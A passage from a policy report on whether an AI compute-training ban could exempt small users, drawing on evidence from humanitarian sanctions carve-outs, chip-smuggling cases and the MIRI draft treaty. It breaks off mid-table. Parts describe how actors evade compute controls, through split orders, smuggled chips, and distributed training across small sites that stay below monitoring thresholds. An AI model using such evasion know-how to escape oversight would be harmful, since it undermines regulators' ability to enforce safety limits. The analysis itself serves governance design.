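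The two percentages may not measure the same thing. If they do, and if the rise started from the reduced level, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. Debarre blames the increase on outside events and on some correspondent banks, which pass payments between banks that have no direct relationship. She does not name the events, but war had broken out in Gaza a month earlier. One organization's figures cannot show how much the resolution contributed to either change.

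The rest of Debarre's evidence comes from interviews and roundtables, mostly with aid officials who wanted the Security Council to extend the exemption. Ireland, which co-wrote the resolution, funded the paper. Some of the examples are still specific enough to be useful evidence. Money-transfer companies in Libya and northwest Syria began serving aid groups they had previously turned away. In Yemen, an organization got blocked payments released by explaining the carve-outs to the bank's head of compliance.

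Carve-outs can take a long time to change how companies behave. One aid organization told Debarre that the 2010 Somalia exemption had only recently done so. The exemption was renewed yearly until 2020, which may have given banks little reason to rewrite their procedures.

The most recent survey comes from the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns for charities' access to banking. In November and December 2025 it questioned 20 nonprofits and 11 financial institutions and funders for a submission to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The group urged FATF to mark the United States down.

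At least 15 of the 20 nonprofits surveyed had suffered delayed or rejected wire transfers, and at least seven had seen a bank close an account or freeze assets. These answers cover the whole period since 2016 and don't separate older problems from recent ones. Three nonprofits said the American licenses of December 2022 and the guidance that followed had improved their access, seven saw no change over the period and ten were unsure. Eighteen of the 20 had budgets above $1 million, so the survey provides little evidence about small charities, which probably find it harder to argue with a bank.

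The institutions' answers are more useful on timing because the network asked about the previous three years, roughly the time since the resolution was adopted. Five had declined new accounts or new funding relationships with nonprofits, four had closed or restricted existing ones, and two had resumed or expanded services. Refusals therefore continued after December 2022, but the answers do not show whether they became rarer. Only four of the 11 respondents were ordinary banks, and the questions did not distinguish a bank closing an account from a foundation ending a grant.

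The British evidence has the same limit. Civil Society's *Banks told to improve Islamophobia training as Muslim charities report access issues* (2025) describes a study that the Muslim Charities Forum, an umbrella body, published on January 29, 2025. The study covered 19 Muslim charities, according to The Muslim News. Of these, 68% had difficulty opening accounts, 42% had lost banking services completely and 42% had trouble transferring funds. Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* reports that one charity could not pay the doctors and nurses at its hospital for two months.

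Newsio (2025) notes that the response rate was low and that most charities feared reputational damage from being associated with account closures. That fear could have kept some cases from being reported. Charities with the worst experiences may also have been the most likely to respond, which would push the percentages up. The study also doesn't distinguish problems that occurred before the resolution from those that occurred after it.

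Earlier surveys offer only a rough baseline. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* cites a previous Charity & Security Network report, which found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had banking problems. Civil Society's *Most aid charities' bank accounts impacted by counter-terrorism regulations, finds report* (2018) covers a 2017 Charity Finance Group survey of 34 NGOs in Britain, in which four-fifths had met some kind of problem and a seventh had lost accounts. That survey covered international charities in general, while the 42% figure from 2025 covers only Muslim charities, so the difference between them does not show that closures tripled.

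### Why banks still refuse

The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. The Charity & Security Network disagrees, because only one of the 20 nonprofits it surveyed had heard that reason from a bank, and only two of the 11 financial institutions named profitability as a challenge. But seven of the institutions named the cost of compliance, and some also weighed the cost of managing risk against the small income from nonprofit customers. Costs and income determine profit, so the survey is more consistent with the Treasury's view than the network suggests.

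Bank examiners, who inspect banks for compliance, add to the cost. In 2021 regulators revised the examiners' manual to remove the suggestion that all nonprofits are high-risk customers and to state that banks need not collect information on individual donors or beneficiaries. Seven of the 11 institutions still described supervisors' expectations as excessive. One respondent complained that examiners questioned the source of a charity's funds even when most of the money came from the US government.

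A third cause lies outside sanctions law. Debarre points out that the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing contain no humanitarian carve-outs. A bank can therefore be sure that sanctions allow a payment to a clinic in Yemen and still hold it up under those other laws. A compute exemption could have the same problem if it protected a supplier from liability for a treaty offense but left it exposed under export controls.

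### Software firms and Iranian users

The internet license for Iran is the closest available test of how technology firms treat a carve-out. In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, cut off users in Iran from private repositories and paid accounts but left free public repositories open. OFAC's general license at the time covered services for "personal" communication, which poorly describes a private repository that a company uses to build a product. GitHub applied for a specific license instead. In January 2021, after two years of making its case to the government, it announced that it had received one covering all its services, free and paid.

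GitHub therefore refused both because the license was narrow and because the firm was cautious. Microsoft could afford to pay lawyers for two years to regain customers who brought in almost no revenue, but a start-up would have had no reason to.

Slack, a workplace messaging service, went further than the law required. In December 2018, after updating the system that estimates users' locations from their internet addresses, it closed accounts, including those of some people who lived outside Iran and had only visited. Slack apologized, said it had made mistakes and began restoring accounts. It had applied an automatic filter to a very large number of small accounts without reviewing them individually, and the filter could not distinguish an Iranian company from a student in Canada who had visited family in Iran.

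When OFAC dropped the word "personal" from its Iran license in 2022, the Treasury explained that companies had found it burdensome to verify the purpose of communications. There appears to be no systematic count of how many cloud firms opened their services to Iranians afterwards, so it is hard to say whether the change worked. A research exemption that depended on the purpose of each computation would give cloud firms the same problem GitHub had in 2019.

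### Diversion under the humanitarian exemption

In 2022 India warned that terrorist groups would pose as charities, which gave UN officials a reason to look for diversion of aid. In November 2024 OCHA told the South Sudan committee that it had no reports of payments to designated people, or of designated people diverting aid, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee concerning South Sudan Receives Briefing*. OCHA did not rule out that designated people had benefited indirectly from other diversion. It had no such reports for Sudan either. Debarre found that aid groups, governments and UN sanctions experts had seen no evidence that the exemption had caused diversion.

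She separates diversion, in which aid fails to reach the intended recipients, from "incidental benefits" such as the taxes and fees an aid group must pay to work in a place. An armed group's treasury gains from both, which is one reason the two sides of the argument often seem to describe different situations.

How far an absence of reports should reassure us depends on who does the reporting. IASC, the committee that coordinates the main relief agencies, explains that OCHA's country offices gather the information with help from aid organizations working there. SIGAR's *A Broken Aid System* (2025), from the American inspector general for Afghanistan, argues that such organizations have an incentive to hide or play down diversion to keep their funding.

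SIGAR's report is the most serious challenge to the official picture. Its claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out US aid paid the Taliban at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, duties and utilities | SIGAR audit, 2024 | Documented, and lawful where necessary to deliver aid |
| Groups paid the Taliban for safe access, and the Taliban interfered in purchasing and in the choice of recipients | Three investigations recorded by the US aid agency's inspector general in 2021 | Allegations that officials investigated |
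| UN staff demanded bribes worth 5% to 50% of a contract, and some shared them with the Taliban | Interviews, mostly anonymous | Allegation |
| Only 30% to 40% of donors' money reached the population | One aid organization's estimate | Opinion of an insider |
| Food aid went to a Taliban training camp | An Afghan aid worker who had documented deliveries | Firsthand account; SIGAR could not confirm reports that the Taliban later killed him |

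The documented sum is less than 0.3% of the $3.83 billion that the United States gave between August 2021 and April 2025. SIGAR thinks the true amount was much larger, because UN agencies did not collect figures on what their partners paid. The Express Tribune's *Taliban meddling in Afghanistan aid* (2025) reports that the UN said it took any allegation of corruption extremely seriously. The Star's *Taliban use force to divert international aid, US watchdog says* (2025) reports that a Taliban official said aid organizations distributed aid independently, and that Reuters could not confirm the charges.

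The exemption may not be the cause of the alleged abuses, even if every allegation is true. The Taliban run the government, so they can tax, license and threaten aid groups with or without a Security Council exemption. The 2021 investigations probably concern conduct from before the Afghan exemption, which dates from December of that year. The exemption made the unavoidable payments lawful, and SIGAR could add up $10.9 million of them partly because the organizations had no need to hide them. Debarre reports a similar effect more widely. Before 2022, aid groups followed a custom of "don't ask, don't tell" about such payments, and now they can discuss them with banks and donors.

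### Civil users and the chips that reached restricted institutions

Export law has a clearer case of a government withdrawing a carve-out because it feared abuse. License Exception CIV, short for "civil end-users", let exporters ship certain goods without a license to countries that raised national security concerns for the United States, including China and Russia. The goods had to be controlled for national security reasons alone, and the exporter had to judge that both the buyer and the use were civil.

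BIS abolished the exception in June 2020, saying that these countries were increasingly integrating civilian and military technology development and that it wanted to review the sales in advance. It cited this general trend and appears not to have published a count of diverted shipments. The decision is therefore evidence that officials had stopped trusting the test, but much weaker evidence of how often buyers had cheated.

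The objection applies even to honest buyers. A civilian laboratory can answer every question truthfully at the time of sale and hand over its equipment a year later because its government demands it. A compute exemption for universities would have the same weakness in any country whose government wants to run a barred project.

Cases involving AI chips are better documented. In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese procurement documents showed universities, state research institutes and military bodies buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the United States had restricted them. The buyers included two universities already on the Entity List. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, bought six A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to train a deep-learning model. Reuters could not establish how the sellers had obtained the chips.

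Six A100s provide very little compute. At peak speed, they would take about twenty months to perform 10²³ FLOP and about 170 years to perform 10²⁵.

Intermediaries have moved far larger quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, a newer model. At about $30,000 per chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, over four times the number needed for the hundred-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier. The previous month, prosecutors had charged four people over a separate scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

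These sales broke the ordinary license requirement, and the published accounts describe no abuse of an exception for research or small orders. But the cases show that institutions the rules target want these chips and that some resellers will sell to them. If an exemption let such resellers buy without identifying the final user, some would probably use it.

### Remedies that have a record

Official guidance is the cheapest remedy and the one governments have tried most. It has worked best when someone could show it to the person making the decision, as with the blocked payments in Yemen. It has done less as a general signal. Eight of the 11 institutions in the American survey said that US agencies rarely gave them guidance or outreach on nonprofit customers. By November 2024, according to Debarre, only six UN sanctions committees had published notices explaining the exemption. The committees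 for Yemen, Sudan and the Taliban were among the eight that had not. A study for the Dutch foreign ministry by the Human Security Collective, a Dutch organization, found that banks applied the exemption inconsistently, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

The timing of sanctions can help legitimate users as much as the wording of exemptions. In January 2024 the United States announced new sanctions on the Houthis that would take effect only after thirty days, so that aid groups, banks and shippers could prepare. A similar delay in compute restrictions on a named project would have a serious drawback, because the project could complete nearly a third of a hundred-day training run before they took effect.

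A comfort letter is a government's written assurance that it will not take action against a firm over specified transactions. In 2020, Switzerland and the US Treasury used this approach to set up a payment channel for sales of food and medicine to Iran. The Treasury assured the participating bank that the payments complied with American law, and in return exporters had to disclose detailed information about their business and their Iranian partners. The first payment covered cancer and transplant drugs worth about 2.3 million euros.

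The channel showed that a letter can persuade a bank when a published license has not. But a government official has to examine the business first, which takes much of the work of issuing a specific license. That would make little sense for one order of 64 chips, but it might be worth doing for a letter covering everything a named university rents in a year.

Safe harbors serve the same purpose through a rule that protects a firm that takes certain steps, even if its customer turns out to be a fraud. Debarre lists them among the reassurances that states could offer banks, but gives no example of a humanitarian safe harbor that has produced results. OFAC's assurance that banks may "reasonably rely" on ordinary information comes close to a safe harbor, but its "reason to know" limit is what worries banks.

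Since 1998, a safe harbor in American copyright law has protected hosting firms from damages for their customers' infringement, provided that they do not know of it and remove the material once a rights holder notifies them. Hosting firms accept millions of small customers on those terms without investigating them. The protection also gives a firm a reason to remove lawful material when it gets a complaint, because a dispute might cost it money and removal does not. A cloud firm with a similar safe harbor could well accept a university laboratory and then drop it after an unfounded tip.

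After complaints about account closures, the British government announced rules that will require banks to give customers specific reasons and, in most cases, longer notice, Newsio reports. The Muslim Charities Forum (2025) welcomed the measures but wanted a legal right to a bank account. Reasons and notice would also have been of some help to the American nonprofits, since nine of the 20 had received no explanation for a restriction. A laboratory given three months' notice before losing compute could at least finish an experiment or find another provider.

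Reporting requirements have been better at uncovering information than at reassuring suppliers. SIGAR could total payments to the Taliban only where it could get records, so its figure left out UN agencies that kept none. Before a compute exemption takes effect, regulators should decide what suppliers must record. Cloud firms already bill every customer, so the extra work would be modest compared with a relief agency listing every road toll it pays in Helmand.

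Periodic review depends on those records. The two-year trial for the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions ended well for aid groups, but Debarre found that the expiry date had discouraged suppliers, and even the authorities that enforce sanctions, from changing their practices during the trial. An exemption with a scheduled review and no expiry date would avoid much of this problem. CIV illustrates the opposite risk, since BIS could abolish it by citing a general trend, and its honest users had no published figures to use in its defense.

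### How far the evidence from banks applies to cloud firms

A bank that sees a charity pay a trucking company has to guess what the trucks carried. A cloud firm can see how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and whether a fast network connects them. It cannot tell the purpose of the work from these figures, but it can tell whether the customer is using eight chips or 8,000, and scale is most of what it needs to know to apply a training ban. An exemption based on quantity should therefore give cloud firms more certainty than banks get from a test based on humanitarian purpose.

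Firms that can see more of what their customers do also take on more legal risk. If the laboratory runs its 64 chips at full load for three weeks, the firm has a precise record, and a prosecutor could argue that the record gave the firm reason to know of a prohibited run. The November 2026 rule already treats gaps in customer information as a warning sign or worse. Firms might respond by refusing customers whose usage looks unusual, which would include many researchers.

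For compute providers, as for banks, checking a small customer can cost more than the customer brings in. A student who rents one H100 for a weekend at $2.50 an hour pays $120, and an hour of a compliance officer's time could cost more than that. Slack's automatic account closures are an example of checking done at very low cost. The bank surveys are probably a fair guide to compute, and they suggest that lowering the legal risk will not help the smallest customers much unless checking them costs almost nothing.

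Banks face some pressures that cloud firms do not yet face, such as examiners who visit regularly and question individual accounts, although a treaty body might introduce them for cloud firms. A payment may also need several banks to agree. One American nonprofit told the Charity & Security Network that its dollar transfers were stopped in New York and returned, even after it moved to a regional bank. The laboratory's order needs only one willing cloud firm, though that firm's chip supplier may want to know who its customers are.

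A payment can't be recovered once it reaches an armed group, nor can a chip once it has crossed a border, but a cloud firm can close an account in the middle of a run. If it shuts down a hundred-day run on the fifth day, the customer has had 5% of the compute it wanted and can continue from whatever it has saved only on someone else's chips. The smuggling cases are therefore a better guide to the risks of exempting chip sales than to those of exempting rentals.

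Customers refused by a bank sometimes find other ways to move money. Three of the 20 American nonprofits had turned to cash or to personal and informal payment channels, and another three said they had taken every step on a list that included these methods. The main informal channel is hawala, a network of brokers who transfer money outside the banking system. Four years after the Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan from the Taliban sanctions, monitors reported in United Nations (2025) that hawala was widely used and that formal banks carried only a fraction of the country's cross-border flows. Similarly, researchers who could not get a compute account in their university's name might borrow a colleague's login or pay with a personal card. Their work would then be missing from the records an agency needs to notice a barred project splitting its orders.

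## Where could a small-scale exemption draw its line?

An exemption based on quantity would rely on information cloud firms already have, but lawmakers would still have to choose which quantity to measure and how much of it counts as small.

### What a limit can count

The simplest limit caps the chips a supplier provides to one customer, as the American small-order exception of January 2025 did at 26.9 million TPP a year. A seller can apply such a limit using its own order records. But chips work for years after the sale, so the limit does not control how much training the customer does with them.

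Lawmakers could instead count chips that are linked together, whoever sold them. This would track the danger more closely, since a large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly. An inspector or the operator of a machine room can count linked chips, but a chip seller usually can't, because it does not know what else the customer has installed.

Most proposed bans limit the FLOP in one training run. A developer can estimate that total before starting, but a supplier has to work it out from the number of chips and hours used. The law also has to define where one run ends and the next begins, which is hard when a laboratory trains dozens of small models to compare them.

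The last candidate is a limit set in money. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Suppliers know their prices, and criminal law already uses money limits, such as the €10,000 line in the EU's directive on sanctions offenses. But a dollar buys more computing every year, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so a fixed limit would allow more training over time.

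A spending limit would also miss donated compute. One researcher's group had $70,000 in cloud credits from Oracle, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop. At $2.50 an hour, those credits would buy 28,000 hours on an H100, and the group might pay nothing. A spending limit would have to count such credits at list price.

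### From chips to FLOP

Converting chips into FLOP takes one multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds.

The uncertain term is the useful speed. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips fall short of their peak when they wait for data. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that a large language model trained on 256 chips reached 47.7% of peak speed with existing software, before the paper's own improvements. Large runs also stop for repairs, although *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's run on about 16,000 chips spent over 90% of its time on useful training. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43% of peak, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption for an H100 in a well-run project.

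| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years | 50 years |
| 64 | 2 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ | 15 months | 12 years |
| 750 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 39 days | 13 months |
| 1,700 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 17 days | 170 days |

The 750-chip row corresponds to the 12 million TPP limit in the November 2026 rule, and the 1,700-chip row corresponds to a year's allowance under the old small-order exception.

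A chip limit without a time limit restricts how fast training compute accumulates but not the total. Even 16 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP if run for five years. A limit on chip-hours would cap the total. Sixteen chips running for 90 days use 34,560 chip-hours, as do 144 chips running for ten days, and the FLOP total is the same. A cloud firm can write a number of hours into its contract. A seller can't control how long the buyer runs the chips, so a limit on sales would have to assume that the buyer will run them for their whole working life.

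The assumed speed can be wrong in either direction. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 140 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The run used 128 H100s for a total of 12,000 to 15,000 chip-hours. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for this run. Each chip therefore averaged little more than 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A cloud firm that converted the chip-hours to FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would have overestimated the run's compute about threefold.

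A developer's chips can also run faster than the assumed speed. An H100 performs 8-bit operations, which some training uses, about twice as quickly as 16-bit ones. A statute could avoid arguments about speed by fixing the conversion rate, for example by counting every H100-hour as 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The firm would then multiply its H100-hours by that rate and would not have to defend an engineering estimate in court.

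### The EU threshold and the MIRI draft

The best-known threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft or attack. The Act does not forbid the training. About twenty models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024. A customer with 750 H100s would need a little over a year to train a model above it, so a limit of 750 chips fits the European threshold fairly well.

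It would fit a ban at a lower level badly. The most detailed published draft of such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China enforce these levels:

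- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train without approval or monitoring.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³.

The authors call their numbers best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. This is low by industry standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A customer with 750 H100s would pass the threshold in 39 days.

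The draft also requires any "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor. A cluster is covered if its computing speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be covered. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the authors think few private individuals would exceed the limit.

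The chip limit and the FLOP limits support each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Their draft counts 8-bit operations in full. At the slower rate in the table above, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. At either speed, someone with that much undeclared hardware could reach the monitored range, but reaching the forbidden range would be impractical. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that clusters below 100 would be quite difficult to find.

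An older version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is still on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same FLOP levels but measures clusters by speed alone. According to a note to *Article II*, 16 chips is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. The current text allows for lowering the line to eight chips.

In April 2026, MIRI announced the addition of memory to the definition in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. The old definition already covered chips that trained a model together from different places, but inspectors who found one small site would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a larger network. The new definition covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change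 nearly doubles the cost of secret training across many small sites and requires five times as many sites, which makes discovery more likely. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI had not yet released the full study.

These rules would affect the university laboratory less than one might expect. Its 64 chips are four times the hardware limit, but it would rent them from a cloud firm whose data center the government would already have declared. A university that owned the same chips would have to register them, accept inspectors, and perhaps move them to a larger facility and use them remotely.

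### What academic groups use

The newest survey of academic computing dates from April 2024 and appeared in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (November 2026) still relies on it. The survey circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so its sample may not represent the field. It found that a typical academic AI researcher could use four chips for days at a time, and that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The answers describe individuals or projects rather than whole departments.

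The university laboratory is therefore unusual, since it rents from a cloud firm and wants sixteen times as many chips as the typical researcher can use. Most academics depend on machines that their institutions own. A university's computing center supplies processing power to hundreds of research groups, so it could itself count as a supplier under a compute-supply offense. An exemption written only for commercial cloud firms would not protect it.

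Shared machines are much larger than any one user's share of them. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's older A100s, for every 1,000 active users. The workshop report describes researchers who test a method on one chip at their desk, then move to shared machines with eight A100s each. It also describes a laboratory with 20 A100s of its own, and complaints that large jobs wait so long in campus queues that they never run.

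Whether these cases would be exempt under each of three possible lines, measured in H100s, depends heavily on whose chips the law counts. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100.

| User | Line at 16 | Line at 64 | Line at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher with 4 chips | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with 20 A100s | Covered by speed, but over MIRI's memory limit | Covered | Covered |
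| University laboratory renting 64 H100s | Over | Covered | Covered |
| Research run on 128 H100s | Over | Over | Covered |
| Shared cluster of 355 A100s | Over | Over | Covered |
| 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities in 2024 | Over | Over | Over |

A line at 16 would protect the typical researcher only if the law counted each project separately. If it counted linked chips, as the MIRI draft does, nearly every university cluster would be over the line. A memory measure could also cover laboratories with modest computing power. The laboratory's 20 A100s are together only about as fast as six H100s, but they have 80 gigabytes each, or 1,600 in total, so the 2026 definition would cover them if they are connected or share a room.

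The 128-chip run shows why a limit based only on the number of chips can mislead. The run used eight times the hardware limit in the MIRI draft, yet at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP it would have needed no approval as a training run. A limit on chip-hours would treat it more fairly. It would also suit the academic calendar, because researchers want far more computing just before conference deadlines, according to the workshop report. A group with an annual allowance of chip-hours could use 100 chips for a week in May and four for the rest of the year.

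Typical figures for computing power don't reflect the small number of heavy users. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found reported computing power concentrated in a small share of them. Many papers did not report their hardware, so that share may be larger or smaller than it looks. The study also found that computing power explained little of the difference in citations between papers. A tight limit might therefore harm the field less than its members fear, although published papers don't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of chips.

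### Aggregation rules and what they link

How well an aggregation rule stops customers from splitting their orders depends on the link it uses to add them up.

Adding up everything one customer buys is the easiest rule for a supplier to apply, but "customer" is hard to define. Suppose a limit of 750 chips applied to each university as a whole. If twelve unrelated laboratories at one university each rented 64 H100s, the total would be 768, and the twelfth would lose its exemption because of the other eleven's rentals. Treating each laboratory as a customer would avoid that, but someone who controlled several laboratories could then claim a separate allowance for each.

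A rule can also depend on how computers are physically connected. The MIRI draft does this with tests of location and network speed, which an inspector can measure without knowing what the computers are used for. Physical tests also cover harmless users whose computers are close together, such as a hospital and a physics department that share a machine room.

The most important link between chips is a common training run. A rule that counted together all the chips working on one run would cover a divided project wherever the chips were, without including unrelated chips nearby. This link is also the hardest to prove, because the evidence is in the customer's own records. MIRI's revised definition reflects this difficulty by keeping the test of common work and adding something easier to count.

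An exemption also needs a set period over which compute use is added up. If it allows 64 chips for 90 days, a laboratory that renews its order four times a year will use 8 × 10²³ FLOP, four-fifths of the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft. Adding up the previous twelve months' use at every renewal would prevent this, without creating a date on which everyone's total resets to zero.

These rules could work together in a compute exemption. For example, a law might apply one limit to each declared project and another to each institution's total. A project that exceeded its limit would lose the exemption, but a university that exceeded its total would only have to send the authorities a list of its projects. The twelfth laboratory could then keep working while an official checked whether the twelve were separate.

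The MIRI draft would supply some of the combined records these rules need. Governments would update a register of covered clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. The draft also bars governments from breaking up clusters or rotating chips among sites to escape monitoring. Chips below the limit would stay off the register, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when people combined them.

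### Limits that loosen over time

Developers can train increasingly capable models within a fixed FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Pistillo and colleagues give a slightly slower rate, equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

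At the faster rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. At either rate, a run at the limit would match a run ten times larger today after about two to two and a half years. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of average progress at once.

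A legislature could lower the limit each year to compensate, but this would soon affect small users. A limit of 16 H100s, divided by three each year, would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. The typical researcher with four chips would then exceed it if those chips were H100s. A limit of 750 would fall to 28 after three years, which would exclude the university laboratory. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and partly for this reason they would restrict research into better training methods.

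The arithmetic is less reliable than it looks because both rates describe years in which companies spent heavily on improving their methods, and progress would probably slow if a treaty forbade the largest runs. Automatically lowering a limit by a factor of three would then restrict universities further to offset improvements that nobody had made. Hardware improvements are easier to handle, because a limit written in H100-equivalents or TPP accounts for faster chips automatically, while a limit on the number of chips does not.

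### Work that a training count may miss

Developers can improve a model without a large new training run, most commonly by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, set in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked, counted fine-tuning at all. They propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because a model's general performance starts to improve by a statistically significant amount at about that point.

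The MIRI draft uses a fixed amount instead, and the two rules can conflict. DeepSeek-R1, whose model weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 15% rule, fine-tuning it would not count until it reached 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, 2.5% of the original. The university laboratory's 64 chips would reach that amount in about 45 days. Scher and colleagues set the level low because people already have copies of many powerful models, which a ban on new training cannot remove.

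Pistillo and Villalobos describe other gaps. A developer can train a new model on the outputs of an older one, which may cut the computing needed by up to a factor of ten. It can also have a finished model do far more calculation for each answer, which makes up for some missing training. They warn that their figures come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes.

Counting more kinds of work closes such gaps but catches more honest users. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to create artificial training data. The MIRI draft treats a large-scale search for good training settings as a training run if it changes a model's parameters. A laboratory that trained 200 small models to compare their settings might therefore have to add up the computing for all of them.

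For a supplier, a limit on chip-hours avoids most of these questions because it counts every hour, whatever the chips are doing. The 16-chip allowance of 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days stays below MIRI's limits on both new training and fine-tuning. But a chip-hour limit also restricts customers who do no training. A hospital that ran an existing model for its doctors all year could use up an allowance meant to limit experiments.

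### A fixed line or a scheduled revision

A fixed line has advantages in criminal law. An employee who approves an order needs to know that day whether it is lawful, and a number is easier to apply than a judgment about danger. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording, citing the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Universities would benefit too, because a doctoral project can last four years and a rule change could disrupt it. A fixed line also gives governments fewer chances to tighten an exemption for reasons that have little to do with safety.

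The argument for revising the line is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Suppose a treaty banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and exempted customers who used up to 64 H100s for 90 days, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the banned level. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three a year, an exempt customer could, after about eighteen months, train models as capable as those the treaty was originally meant to ban. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that every compute threshold come with a way of updating it. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold, and the vetoed California bill would have given a state agency the same task from January 2027.

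Who may revise the limit matters as much as how often it is revised. Under the current MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the FLOP levels or the cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto. The older version gave the decision to a majority of fifteen states. Under the current draft, either country could block an urgent reduction from lasting beyond thirty days, and suppliers would then have to adjust to the lower limit and back again.

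A timetable for changing the limit could give suppliers most of the certainty of a fixed one. The treaty body might review the limit once a year and announce any change six months before it took effect. Orders already accepted could continue under the old limit until they ended, for at most perhaps 90 days. If the appropriate limit fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 during the six-month notice period, so the drafters could keep the notice period and set the original limit that much lower. Emergency reductions would need a different rule for existing orders, because the emergency might be a run that a customer had already started.

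## Should universities and safety researchers be exempt?

Wherever lawmakers set a compute limit, some researchers will want to exceed it. A law could refuse all of them, exempt certain institutions, exempt certain purposes, or require a decision on each project. Suppose a treaty forbade training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and a university laboratory, an independent nonprofit that studies AI safety, and an AI company's safety team each asked a cloud firm for 64 H100s for 90 days to train one model. Each run would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

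| Rule | University laboratory | Independent nonprofit | Company safety team | What the cloud firm must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | The size of the run |
| Exemption for accredited universities | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Accreditation |
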